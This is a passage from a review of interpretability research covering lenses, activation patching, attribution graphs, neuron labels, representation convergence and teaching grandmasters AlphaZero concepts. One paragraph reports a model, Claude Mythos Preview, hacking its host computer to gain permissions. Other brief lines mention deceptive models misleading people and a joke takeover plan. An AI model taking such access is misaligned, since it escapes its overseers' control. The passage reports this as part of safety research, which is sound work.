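### Reading and swapping activations

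Some methods name what is happening at a given point in a model without a catalogue of features. They rely on the structure of the transformer, the design most language models use. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token. Attention components move information between tokens, blocks of neurons process each token separately, and both add their results to the list. At the end, the model multiplies the list by a grid of weights to get a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

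The logit lens applies that last step early. If h is the running list after some layer and W is the final grid, the lens computes Wh and shows which tokens the model would rank highest if it stopped there. Barez and colleagues describe a twelve-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B. The right continuation, C, might enter the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and reach first place only at the last layer. The lens produces a ranked list of words for each layer, which is easy to read, but earlier layers may not arrange information the way the final grid requires. Even when a word appears, the lens doesn't show that later layers use it.

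A newer version, the Jacobian lens, first estimates how changes in the running list affect the model's later output, averaged over many prompts. Researchers have used it to look for the unspoken step in questions such as which currency people use in the country with the Eiffel Tower. The lens showed "France", which was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with "China", the answer changed to match, which shows that the model was using what the lens had found. The lens still reads one token at a time, so it may show "photo" for a longer word such as "photoperiodism".

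In activation patching, researchers replace an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run, to see whether the output changes. For example, they might ask the model which city has the Eiffel Tower, then ask the same about the Colosseum, and save the activations from both runs. They then run the Colosseum prompt again, replace one activation with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run, and let the computation continue. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the inserted activation contained something about the landmark that later layers used.

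Researchers can measure the effect by subtracting the logit for Rome from the logit for Paris. Suppose the difference is 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, −4 on the Colosseum prompt, and 2 on the Colosseum prompt after the swap. The swap covers 6 of the 8 points between the two runs, so it recovers 75% of the effect. Researchers repeat this for many layers, tokens and components to map where a swap changes this difference.

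That map depends on the prompts researchers choose. A component that encodes only that the sentence is about a famous building will have about the same activation in both runs, so swapping it has little effect. The label is uncertain too, since an activation that encodes the Eiffel Tower, Paris or France would push the answer in the same direction. Further prompts can help distinguish these. If the activation encodes the tower, putting it into a question about when the Colosseum was finished might produce 1889, the year the tower was finished, while an activation for Paris should not.

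The staircase network shows another difficulty, because a researcher who tested one neuron at a time would find that both hidden neurons matter but would not find the rule. When both inputs are on, the hidden activations are 2 and 1 and the output is 0. When only one is on, they are 1 and 0 and the output is 1. If we run the network with both inputs on but replace the second activation with its value from the one-input case, the output becomes 2. If we replace only the first, it becomes −1. The network never produces 2 or −1 on any of its four real inputs. We get 1 only by replacing both activations.

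### Attribution graphs

To see how parts work together, researchers build attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features contribute to one another and to the output on a single prompt. They first train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the model's blocks of neurons. They then replace those blocks with the transcoder, keep the original attention patterns for the prompt, and add a correction for the transcoder's errors. A feature's contribution to a later feature is then roughly its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. Researchers remove the weak connections and label what remains.

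Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used such graphs to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In their best-known example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features related to Texas and to capitals together lead to "Austin". The researchers then altered features to check that the connections were real. The graph shows the answer and also an intermediate step that people would take themselves.

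The method's results are often less clear than this. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) reports that it yields readable graphs for only about 35% of prompts and works poorly on long prompts and long chains of reasoning. Even a readable graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't show why the model attended to "Dallas". The corrections make the graph match the model on a given prompt, but they stand for computation that nobody has named. When researchers left them out of an 18-layer model and relied entirely on the transcoder, the top prediction matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts.

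### The cat-and-car neuron again

All this effort assumed that neurons were the wrong parts to name. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned that assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that describing a language model's computation in terms of its own neurons need not take a longer list of active parts than describing it in terms of autoencoder features. They then built a method that traces circuits directly through the neurons, which avoids the errors a transcoder introduces. A short list of neurons may still be hard to interpret, though, because each neuron could respond to a mix of unrelated things.

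Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that most of them aren't. His essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, returns to the cat-and-car neuron. He had seen its grid of top images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what they might all show, and decided that the neuron detects V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds that it responds to V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

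The flames and pool tables are the best evidence for the new label. If training had packed cats and cars together only because they rarely appear in the same image, there would be no particular reason for the neuron to respond to a pointed flame. Cammarata helped spread the older view as an author of influential work on vision neurons in 2020. He now thinks much of what looked like arbitrary packing is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and adds related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

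In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of these neurons have one main meaning. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main meaning, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3.

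A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation range. Many neurons in modern language models can have both positive and negative activations, and the network can use the two poles differently. Cammarata therefore labels each neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations separately.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. The "do it yourself" neuron shows why he and Cammarata can disagree about the same evidence. Each step in its growth makes sense, but its first and last patterns share no letters or meaning. Whether it has a single meaning depends on whether a chain of related patterns counts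 as one job or all its inputs must share a single property.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

The 1.7%, 70% and 90% figures measure different things, so they can't be read as a single trend. The 1.7% figure, from 2023, came from an automated test on the whole of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, and for 5,203 neurons the explanation captured more than half of the variation in the activations. The 70% figure is a judgement about whether a neuron has one main meaning. The V-shape neuron could pass that test even if the words "V shape" were a poor guide to how active it will be on a given picture. Some of the increase surely comes from better tools, but some may come from a less strict test, and we can't tell from the figures how much. The sample size is a minor issue, since with 500 neurons chosen at random, the sampling error would be only about four percentage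 points either way.

The 90% figure comes from a different model and counts poles rather than neurons. If 10% of poles lack one main job, then between 10% and 20% of neurons have at least one such pole, depending on how often two of them belong to the same neuron. The other 80% to 90% of neurons have one main job at each pole, but the two jobs can be unrelated, and an observer who expected one label per neuron would call those neurons polysemantic.

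*Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes an earlier experiment that used yet another standard, whether people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for a neuron. They could for 35% of the neurons in an ordinary model, and for 60% after the researchers changed the rule that neurons apply to their inputs. The 35% share is about twenty times the automated figure for GPT-2 XL, and the researchers reached it without a new theory of neurons. Measuring how much has changed would require running the 2023 test on Cammarata's new labels for the same 500 neurons.

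### How much depends on the observer

Cammarata also writes that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron", because it means only that nobody has a good explanation yet. The usual definition makes this partly true, since it refers to inputs that people see as unrelated. He gives the example of a neuron in a leading language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but then he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them, and translated the Bengali and found the connection there too. A reader who knew Bengali and Base64 might never have thought the neuron was a mixture.

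The observer may also lack the concept. A comment under *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. Its meaning is simple, but a researcher who knows little thermodynamics would not recognise it from a few examples. Brain scientists face a related problem. Binxu Wang, a neuroscientist at Harvard, warns in *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’* that calling something a "cat neuron" can mislead, because people chose the test images and may have left out what the neuron responds to most. She and Carlos Ponce use generative AI to adjust the images according to the neuron's responses.

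Besides missing real connections, as in these cases, observers can invent connections that don't exist. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay sympathetic to Cammarata, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, then suggests that Italy makes all of them. But Italy makes many things, and a determined reader could find something in common among almost any six objects. AI tools that propose thousands of labels make it even easier to invent such connections.

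The label needs to be tested on new inputs, because a person can notice a connection that doesn't predict when the neuron activates. If the neuron really responds to Italian products, it should be active for Italian cheese and inactive for Japanese sports cars. Cammarata's claim is convincing for the neurons whose descriptions have passed such a test. It is reasonable to bet that the other neurons can be described too, but his audit would support that bet better if it reported how well each label predicts activation.

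### Labels and understanding

A label that passes this test still describes only part of what a neuron does. "V shape" describes what makes the neuron active, but not what the rest of the network does as a result. Cammarata similarly says he used to think of neurons as nouns and now thinks of them more as control flow, the part of a program that determines which steps run next. On that view, what a neuron lets through matters more than what it detects.

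Anthropic ran into this with its model Claude Mythos Preview, which sometimes took overly aggressive actions, such as hacking the computer it was running on to get more permissions. Researchers found active features for security risks and unsafe code. When they suppressed these features, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise risks and hold back. The labels were accurate, but someone who had only the labels might have expected the model to become safer. By the four tests of understanding, the labels helped explain what the model had detected but were misleading as a guide to changing it.

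Pafla and colleagues make the more basic objection that researchers bring their own categories to a network, group its features until they fit, and then treat those categories as discoveries. In the Dallas example, people grouped the features by hand and chose the names. This is a real danger, and the random-network result shows how easily plausible labels can appear where nothing was learned. But researchers can test a name by intervening on the network, and the result doesn't depend on their categories. If changing the "Texas" features had not affected the answer, the name would have been wrong, however natural it seemed. Even a name that survives such tests may be only one of several possible descriptions, since more than one circuit can fit the same behaviour.

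Even if researchers overcame all this and labelled every part correctly, the labels might not fully describe the model. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* identifies a common assumption that a large enough catalogue of features would be a complete description. The staircase network is a small counterexample. "Counts the inputs that are on" and "active only when both are on" are correct labels for its two hidden neurons, but neither contains the rule "exactly one", which comes from how the output weights combine the neurons. A person who has the labels and the weights can easily work out the rule because there are only two neurons to combine.

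Researchers have also named parts of a small language model with two layers. In the sequence A B C A B, one attention component writes information about each token into the position after it. A second component, called an induction head, can then use this information to find the C that followed the earlier B and copy it. The names describe what the parts do, and the explanation includes how the second depends on the first. A reader can use it to predict the model's behaviour on untried sequences. Larger models also have induction heads, but they are mixed in with many other components, and the explanation is less complete.

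Nanda's second objection concerns this step from parts to whole. He accepts that people may be able to understand some of what a neuron does, but thinks it will be hard to guarantee a complete understanding. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The number of possible combinations makes this kind of interaction hard to rule out. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and far more groups of three. Most pairs probably have no important joint effect, but researchers don't know in advance which ones do. A commenter on *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* adds that a network might work mostly with real features that people find very hard to understand.

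Cammarata is more hopeful. He compares the work to a crossword, in which every answer makes the next one easier, and thinks that understanding a whole network may be easier than picking out one worrying concept such as deception. AI agents could do much of the labelling. The comparison holds if labels constrain each other as crossword answers do, so that a wrong label soon conflicts with its neighbours. A label as broad as "pointed things" would rarely conflict with anything, so researchers taking this approach need more precise labels. They also need to know how each neuron affects the ones after it.

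## Whether people can learn concepts that only the machine has

Labels such as "V shape" and "Texas" work because readers already know what they mean. A network may have learned something that nobody has a word for, and then a researcher can only label it with the nearest familiar idea. To understand it properly, people would have to learn a new concept from the machine, much as medical students learn to see signs of disease in X-rays that they couldn't see at first.

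### Two overlapping sets

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures the problem as two overlapping circles, H and M. H contains what humans represent, along with the knowledge and abilities this gives them, and M contains the same for a machine. The overlap, M∩H, is what both have, H−M is what only people have, and M−H is what only the machine has. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev, Kim and colleagues argue that most interpretability research has tried to fit everything in M into the overlap. Their standard example of something in M−H is a move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo made in 2016 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which surprised both Lee and the commentators.

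A machine can outperform people without having anything in M−H. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any accountant, but it uses a method that people gave it. Schut and colleagues therefore exclude performance that comes from computing power alone. They include both new knowledge and new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, so a new connection between two familiar ideas belongs in M−H.

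The set of human concepts, H, differs between people and changes over time. A beginner lacks concepts that every grandmaster has, and AlphaGo's move is now part of what Go players know. So we have to ask whether a particular group of people can learn a particular concept, and how anyone would tell that they had.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Networks use some patterns in photographs that people cannot see. Researchers had known for years that changes too small for a person to notice can make a network classify a photograph of a dog as a cat, and many regarded this as a malfunction. Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that these changes can contain information useful for classifying normal photographs. They altered each photograph in a collection until a network gave a chosen wrong answer, then relabelled the photograph with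 that answer. To a person, the new collection looked like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels, such as dogs labelled "cat". A second network trained only on this collection did far better than guessing on normal, correctly labelled photographs. Only the invisible changes connected the mislabelled dogs to real cats, so real cat photographs must contain the same patterns.

These patterns belong in M−H, at least for a person looking at a photograph. But people can understand things they can't see. Astronomers know a great deal about radio waves because instruments turn them into pictures and numbers. Someone who found a short description of one of these image patterns could measure it and reason about it. The experiment doesn't show whether such a description exists.

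### Whether models come to represent the same things

If every good learner ended up with the same representation of the world, M−H might shrink as models improved. Huh and colleagues proposed something close to this in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in design, training data, or whether they process text or images. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to people. If brains share this representation too, larger models and models trained on a wider range of tasks should match recordings of brain activity more closely.

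Researchers test this by comparing the relations between inputs in each model. They can't compare activations one by one, because the seventh neuron in one model has no counterpart in another. Suppose the three closest items to "dog" are "wolf", "fox" and "cat" in one model and "wolf", "fox" and "cow" in another. The two models share two of the three neighbours. A broader measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities among all the inputs, including pairs that are far apart, and gives 1 for a perfect match.

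Such scores can rise with model size for reasons unrelated to learning, as Gröger and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The score that two unrelated representations get by chance depends on how wide the layers are. Researchers also often compare many pairs of layers and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a lucky match. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 48 layers have 2,304. After correcting for both effects, Gröger and colleagues still found that models agree about near neighbours, but they found little evidence of agreement about the overall arrangement. An October 2026 reply, *From Plato to Aristotle*, shows that the correction can remove the overall trend when researchers apply it to the best match over layers, so it is still unclear whether models converge in their overall arrangement.

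*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models had a CKA similarity of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. On this measure, training made the models less alike, and much of their similarity came from their shared design. The remaining similarity was concentrated in how the models process their input, and was greatest on hard problems where their reasoning failed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence so far fits a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

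Most of this evidence compares models with each other, so we can't infer much from it about how far M overlaps with H. Two models can also both place dogs near wolves but use that similarity quite differently. If people and models agreed on which things are similar, that would still help people learn from examples, because a learner has to notice what the examples have in common.

### Chess from a shuffled start

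Chess allows a more direct comparison, because players have spent centuries naming its concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many of these concepts from the activations of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, without training on human games. Some of the overlap between M and H must therefore come from the game itself rather than from imitating people.

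Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested how robust the overlap is using a different network, which has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict from a layer's activations whether a concept is present, for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). The probes were right up to 85% of the time in early layers, but typically only 50% to 65% of the time by layer 15 of 18.

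They then used Chess960, a version of the game that shuffles the pieces on the back row, so that memorised openings are useless. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on these positions. One kind of probe fell from 83.6% to 72.4% accuracy on knight outposts, while another fell only from 70.6% to 69.2% on control of the centre. The abstract gives the drop as 10–20%, but the drops in the 18 comparisons in the results range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average less than 8.

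Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than an abstract understanding of the concepts. The network's play supports this conclusion, since it falls to nearly amateur level in Chess960. But the probes were also trained only on ordinary positions, so part of the drop in their accuracy may come from the probes themselves.

The decline in deeper layers is also weaker evidence of "alien" thinking, their term, than it looks. In the staircase network, a probe on the hidden layer could easily detect whether both inputs are on, but a probe on the output could not, because the output is 0 both when the two inputs are on and when they are off. The output doesn't have to preserve that information because the network has already used it. A chess network could likewise use control of the centre to choose a move but retain little trace of it in the last layers.

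A familiar concept can also look foreign because a tool has broken it into pieces. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes about twenty sparse autoencoder features with labels such as words beginning with "Port", words related to absorption, and descriptions of triangles. Together, these features traced a curve in the model's activations that ordered words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". The model had learned to rhyme, but someone who had only the labels might have concluded that it groups words in a way no person would.

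### How to look for a concept without a name

A probe can only find concepts that someone has already labelled, so it can't discover anything in M−H. Schut and colleagues instead used AlphaZero's own choices, which don't need labels. AlphaZero's network takes a chess position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these to explore possible continuations, and the program plays the first move of the best line it finds.

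The researchers compared that line with a worse one that the search had also explored. They assumed that the reason for the choice might be a concept, and that the concept corresponds to a direction in the activations of one layer, written as a list of numbers v. A position's score for the concept is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching number in v. If the concept explains the choice, positions in the chosen line should score at least as high as those at the same depth in the worse line. So they solved

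minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations t moves into the chosen line, z⁻ₜ is the same for the worse line, and T is the number of moves compared. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in v, the same measure that penalises long descriptions in a sparse autoencoder. Keeping it small makes most of the numbers zero. Schut and colleagues want this because a concept, as a unit of knowledge, should contain nothing irrelevant. (Taken literally, a v made only of zeros would satisfy every condition, so a working version also has to require some minimum gap between the two lines.)

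Suppose the layer has only three neurons and the minimum gap is 1. Subtracting the activations in the worse line from those in the chosen line gives (2, 1, 0) after the first move and (2, −1, 1) after the second. The list v = (0.5, 0, 0) gives a gap of exactly 1 both times, and any other list that reaches the minimum both times has a larger sum of absolute values. The concept the method finds would therefore use only the first neuron.

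The two layers they searched each have 16,384 neurons instead of three. To reduce noise, they also compared the chosen line with several worse lines that branched off at different moves. When a plan was good because it avoided something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports tests of the method on concepts that chess players already label. In the first of the two layers, the inequalities held on new positions 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces and 92% for a standard set of strategic themes. Pushing the activations in the direction of a theme could also make AlphaZero solve more puzzles on that theme. This suggests that the network uses these directions, not just that they can be read from its activations.

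### Keeping what is new and can be taught

The method produced many vectors that represented well-known ideas or applied to only one position. To find more advanced concepts, the researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, and then applied two filters.

The teachability filter tested whether one player could learn a concept from another. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. The researchers trained it to match the finished program's move probabilities on prototypes, which are positions that illustrate the concept, and tested it on prototypes it hadn't seen. The student improved much less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes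 brought the student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The novelty filter checked whether a concept was missing from human chess. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games through the network, and as many from AlphaZero's own games. From the network's activations on each set, they extracted a list of basic patterns, then measured how accurately they could rebuild the concept's vector by adding up patterns from it. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave a smaller error than the grandmasters' patterns, however many they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would have survived both.

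They also had some evidence that AlphaZero's games contained something new. In the first of the two layers they searched, the network's activations varied in 8,269 independent directions on positions from AlphaZero's games and 7,857 on positions from grandmasters' games, although the positions themselves were about equally varied.

However, the novelty filter treats H as whatever AlphaZero's network represents when it processes human games, which leaves out ideas that players know but don't play. A grandmaster may have considered an idea many times and rejected it as too risky. The filter would count that idea as new, although the grandmaster already has the concept and only disagrees about its value. The concepts it finds are better described as rare in human games than as new to people.

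### Four grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four of the world's best players. The 2023 version thanks Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave for taking part, but the scores are anonymous. Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts.

In the first phase, the players solved four puzzles for each concept, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. In the second, the players studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never named or described a concept, so the players had to work out what the puzzles had in common.

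| Grandmaster | Before | After | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |

(The 2025 paper prints the last score as 7 of 15, but the gain it states, 6 percentage points, fits 7 of 16.)

All four players improved, from a combined 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The result therefore depends on a gain of 11 puzzles, nearly half of which came from the player who had started with none correct. For the first three players, a single puzzle changes the score by 8 percentage points, and the fourth player improved by one puzzle.

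### A concept learned and a concept missed

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for one concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one of the puzzles before the lesson, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a square near the centre, as chess books recommend. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move left Black's king slightly exposed. In one continuation, White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which beginners learn never to do, and still come out ahead. The same sacrifice would have lost the game without the pawn move.

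In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn advance right in front of its own king. The grandmaster called the idea "not natural". After studying the solutions, the grandmaster found a bishop move that tied an enemy rook to defending a pawn before White started play on the other side of the board, and another move that prevented an enemy pawn advance while making two pieces more active. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as improving one's own pieces and restricting the opponent's while exploiting tactical weaknesses, but they admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles have in common.

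The second concept involves accepting a loss of material, such as a pawn, in return for more space and better-placed pieces. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn move in one of the first puzzles but missed some of the quiet follow-up moves. In a later puzzle, AlphaZero advanced a pawn on the edge of the board instead of winning back material. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move to try to keep the extra material. AlphaZero's calculations continued with two more pawn advances, which left the rook badly placed and Black's pawns weak. Schut and colleagues conclude that the grandmaster hadn't learned the concept, and suggest that it may be inherently difficult or need more examples.

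Strong players know that space can be worth a pawn. If AlphaZero has something here that the grandmaster lacks, it is probably a more accurate evaluation of when that is true. Schut and colleagues suspect this is general. They think human players start from rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, that influence which ideas they consider. On this view, much of M−H in chess consists of familiar ideas weighted differently from how people weight them. That may make it harder to teach, since a player can learn a new idea from one striking example but may need hundreds to adjust a judgement.

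### What the grandmasters' scores show

Across the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But with that average and that split of results, the standard error must be at least about 0.32, so the gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. A cruder check counts only the direction of each change. If gains and losses were equally likely, ten changes would split eight to two or more unevenly about 11% of the time. The improvement may well be real, but the evidence is much weaker than the published standard error suggests, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

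The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. The researchers compared their student networks with students trained on random positions, but they describe no such comparison for the grandmasters. The third-phase puzzles may have been easier by chance, although random allocation makes a large difference less likely. The players may also have learned a general lesson rather than any particular concept. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player could conclude that the answer is usually a quiet move that looks slightly wrong, and do better on the next set. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but think top players are less prone to it because they look for surprising moves anyway. That is plausible, but one of these players went from 0 to 5, and a change in what the player was looking for could explain much of that improvement.

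Each of the four grandmasters had studied different concepts, so the researchers could have separated the two explanations by also testing each player on concepts that only another player had studied. A grandmaster who improved just as much on those concepts would have learned something general about AlphaZero's style.

Even with a perfect control group, a player could find the machine's move without having learned its concept, by choosing the move for a different reason. The score can also miss real learning. In the third phase, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but played something else, which counted as a failure. Asking the players to predict the next few moves would help with both problems, because a player with a different reason would probably continue differently. Including positions that look similar but where the concept doesn't apply would also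 help, since someone who has a concept should know when not to use it.

Still, success on new puzzles is the right kind of evidence that someone has a concept. It corresponds to the last of the four tests of understanding, which is using the concept without the model. The grandmasters may have partly passed that test without being able to explain what they had learned, and the researchers couldn't fully explain it either. This isn't unusual for expert skill. Most people can recognise a friend's walk from across a street but couldn't say how. But such knowledge is hard for others to check, and hard to pass on except by showing the same examples again.

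### Go players after AlphaGo

Go players learned from machines without anyone looking inside a network. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, quotes David Silver on AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, for which he was in Seoul with DeepMind's team. Go players learn early that the shoulder hit, a kind of move, belongs on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played it on the fifth line. Some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Silver says that people now consider the move reasonable.

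Silver also describes how a later program, AlphaGo Zero, changed joseki, the standard sequences that players use in the corners of the board. Over 40 days of training by playing against itself, the program rediscovered the sequences that people use, then abandoned some of them for others that nobody knew. He says human players studied the new sequences, which are now normal in top-level competition.

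If he is right, a large community moved something from M−H into H, which is far more than four grandmasters did in a few sessions. The players had years, thousands of games, and opponents who punished them when they misapplied a new idea. But his account is the recollection of someone who worked on the programs, and adopting a move is even weaker evidence of having its concept than solving a puzzle. A player can memorise a corner sequence without knowing why it works, which would show when an opponent departed from the sequence and the player no longer knew what to do.

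### New words and teaching by conversation

Go players could point to a move on a board, but people studying a language model may have nothing to point to and no word for what they want to discuss. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for adding new words to a model's vocabulary, usually with meanings slightly different from those of existing human words. For example, "machine good" could stand for what the model treats as a good answer, which may differ from what people would call good. People could then use the word when talking to the model and ask it to explain the difference.

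Someone who has only heard the term "machine good" knows just that the model has some standard. They start to learn the concept when they can sort new answers into those that are machine good and those that aren't. Researchers can check the person's sorting against the model. This check is also a useful safeguard, because a model's explanation of the term could be fluent and wrong.

The word is part of a larger proposal called "agentic interpretability", in which a language model would actively help a person understand it over many turns of conversation, while tracking what the person knows and where they are confused. Kim and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks they can't quite do alone but can do with guidance. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It would detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow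 positional play, introduce a concept under a made-up name such as "super_chess_37", and design puzzles at the right level. The player could ask why their own move was worse, which the four grandmasters could not do.

The chess tutor in this position paper is hypothetical, and this kind of teaching depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues accept that a deceptive model could mislead the person it is teaching, and they recommend inspecting the network directly when the stakes are high. They also suggest having the model explain itself while researchers alter its activations, because a false explanation would be harder to keep consistent with what the researchers see.

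Teaching through conversation is also difficult to evaluate. The pupil's replies shape the lesson, so no two people receive the same one, and researchers can't easily isolate what helped. Still, a trial could assign some people to a conversation with the model and others to the same amount of time with examples, then test everyone on the same new problems.

### Explanations that did not teach

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind that used written explanations instead of conversation. Its title refers to a standard that the computer scientist Donald Michie set in 1988. A system meets the standard only if its explanations help people do better on new problems than they would by studying examples alone. The AlphaZero study can't show whether its method meets this standard, because it had no group that studied without AlphaZero's solutions.

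The researchers tried to teach people a strategy for finding a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test splits the possible faults in half. If any one of eight parts could be broken, a test that separates them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other seven gives only 0.54 bits on average. A learning program worked out the strategy as a set of logical rules. Language models then turned the rules into plain English, and other language models scored the results. The researchers checked the highest-rated explanations for errors and chose from among them.

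The analysis covered 144 people. Forty learned from examples with feedback, 62 also received the models' explanations, and 42 received short explanations written by experts instead. Everyone then chose first tests in three kinds of task that reward the same strategy: new circuits, blocked water pipes, and finding a number in an ordered list. The three groups did not differ significantly on any task.

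The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the trial used language models from early 2025 or before, which newer ones have long surpassed. But the strategy was an easy case in one respect, because splitting the possibilities in half is already in H. People use it when they play twenty questions, so ordinary words were enough to explain it. A concept in M−H would probably be harder to put into words.

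The trial also showed that the models' scores were a poor guide to how well an explanation teaches. The judging models scored the machine-written explanations higher than hand-made ones from earlier studies, even though the hand-made ones had helped people learn. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, the short expert explanations helped with circuits, while the longer machine-written ones did not. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. Ai and colleagues think an explanation stops being useful once it takes more effort to follow than the problem takes to solve.

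People may also need to find out whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-analysed 74 studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (2026). They found that AI explanations were correlated with better joint performance by people and AI when people also learned the correct answers, and with worse performance when they didn't.

### A biomarker read from a model

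Teaching is much easier when the machine has found a new connection between things people already understand. Goodfire describes such a case in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, on human DNA and methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. A classifier built on Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood, but nobody knew which properties of the fragments it was using.

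The researchers expected methylation to matter most, because earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and traced which features contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with DNA fragment length. Biologists already studied fragment length in cancer detection, but had not explored it systematically for Alzheimer's.

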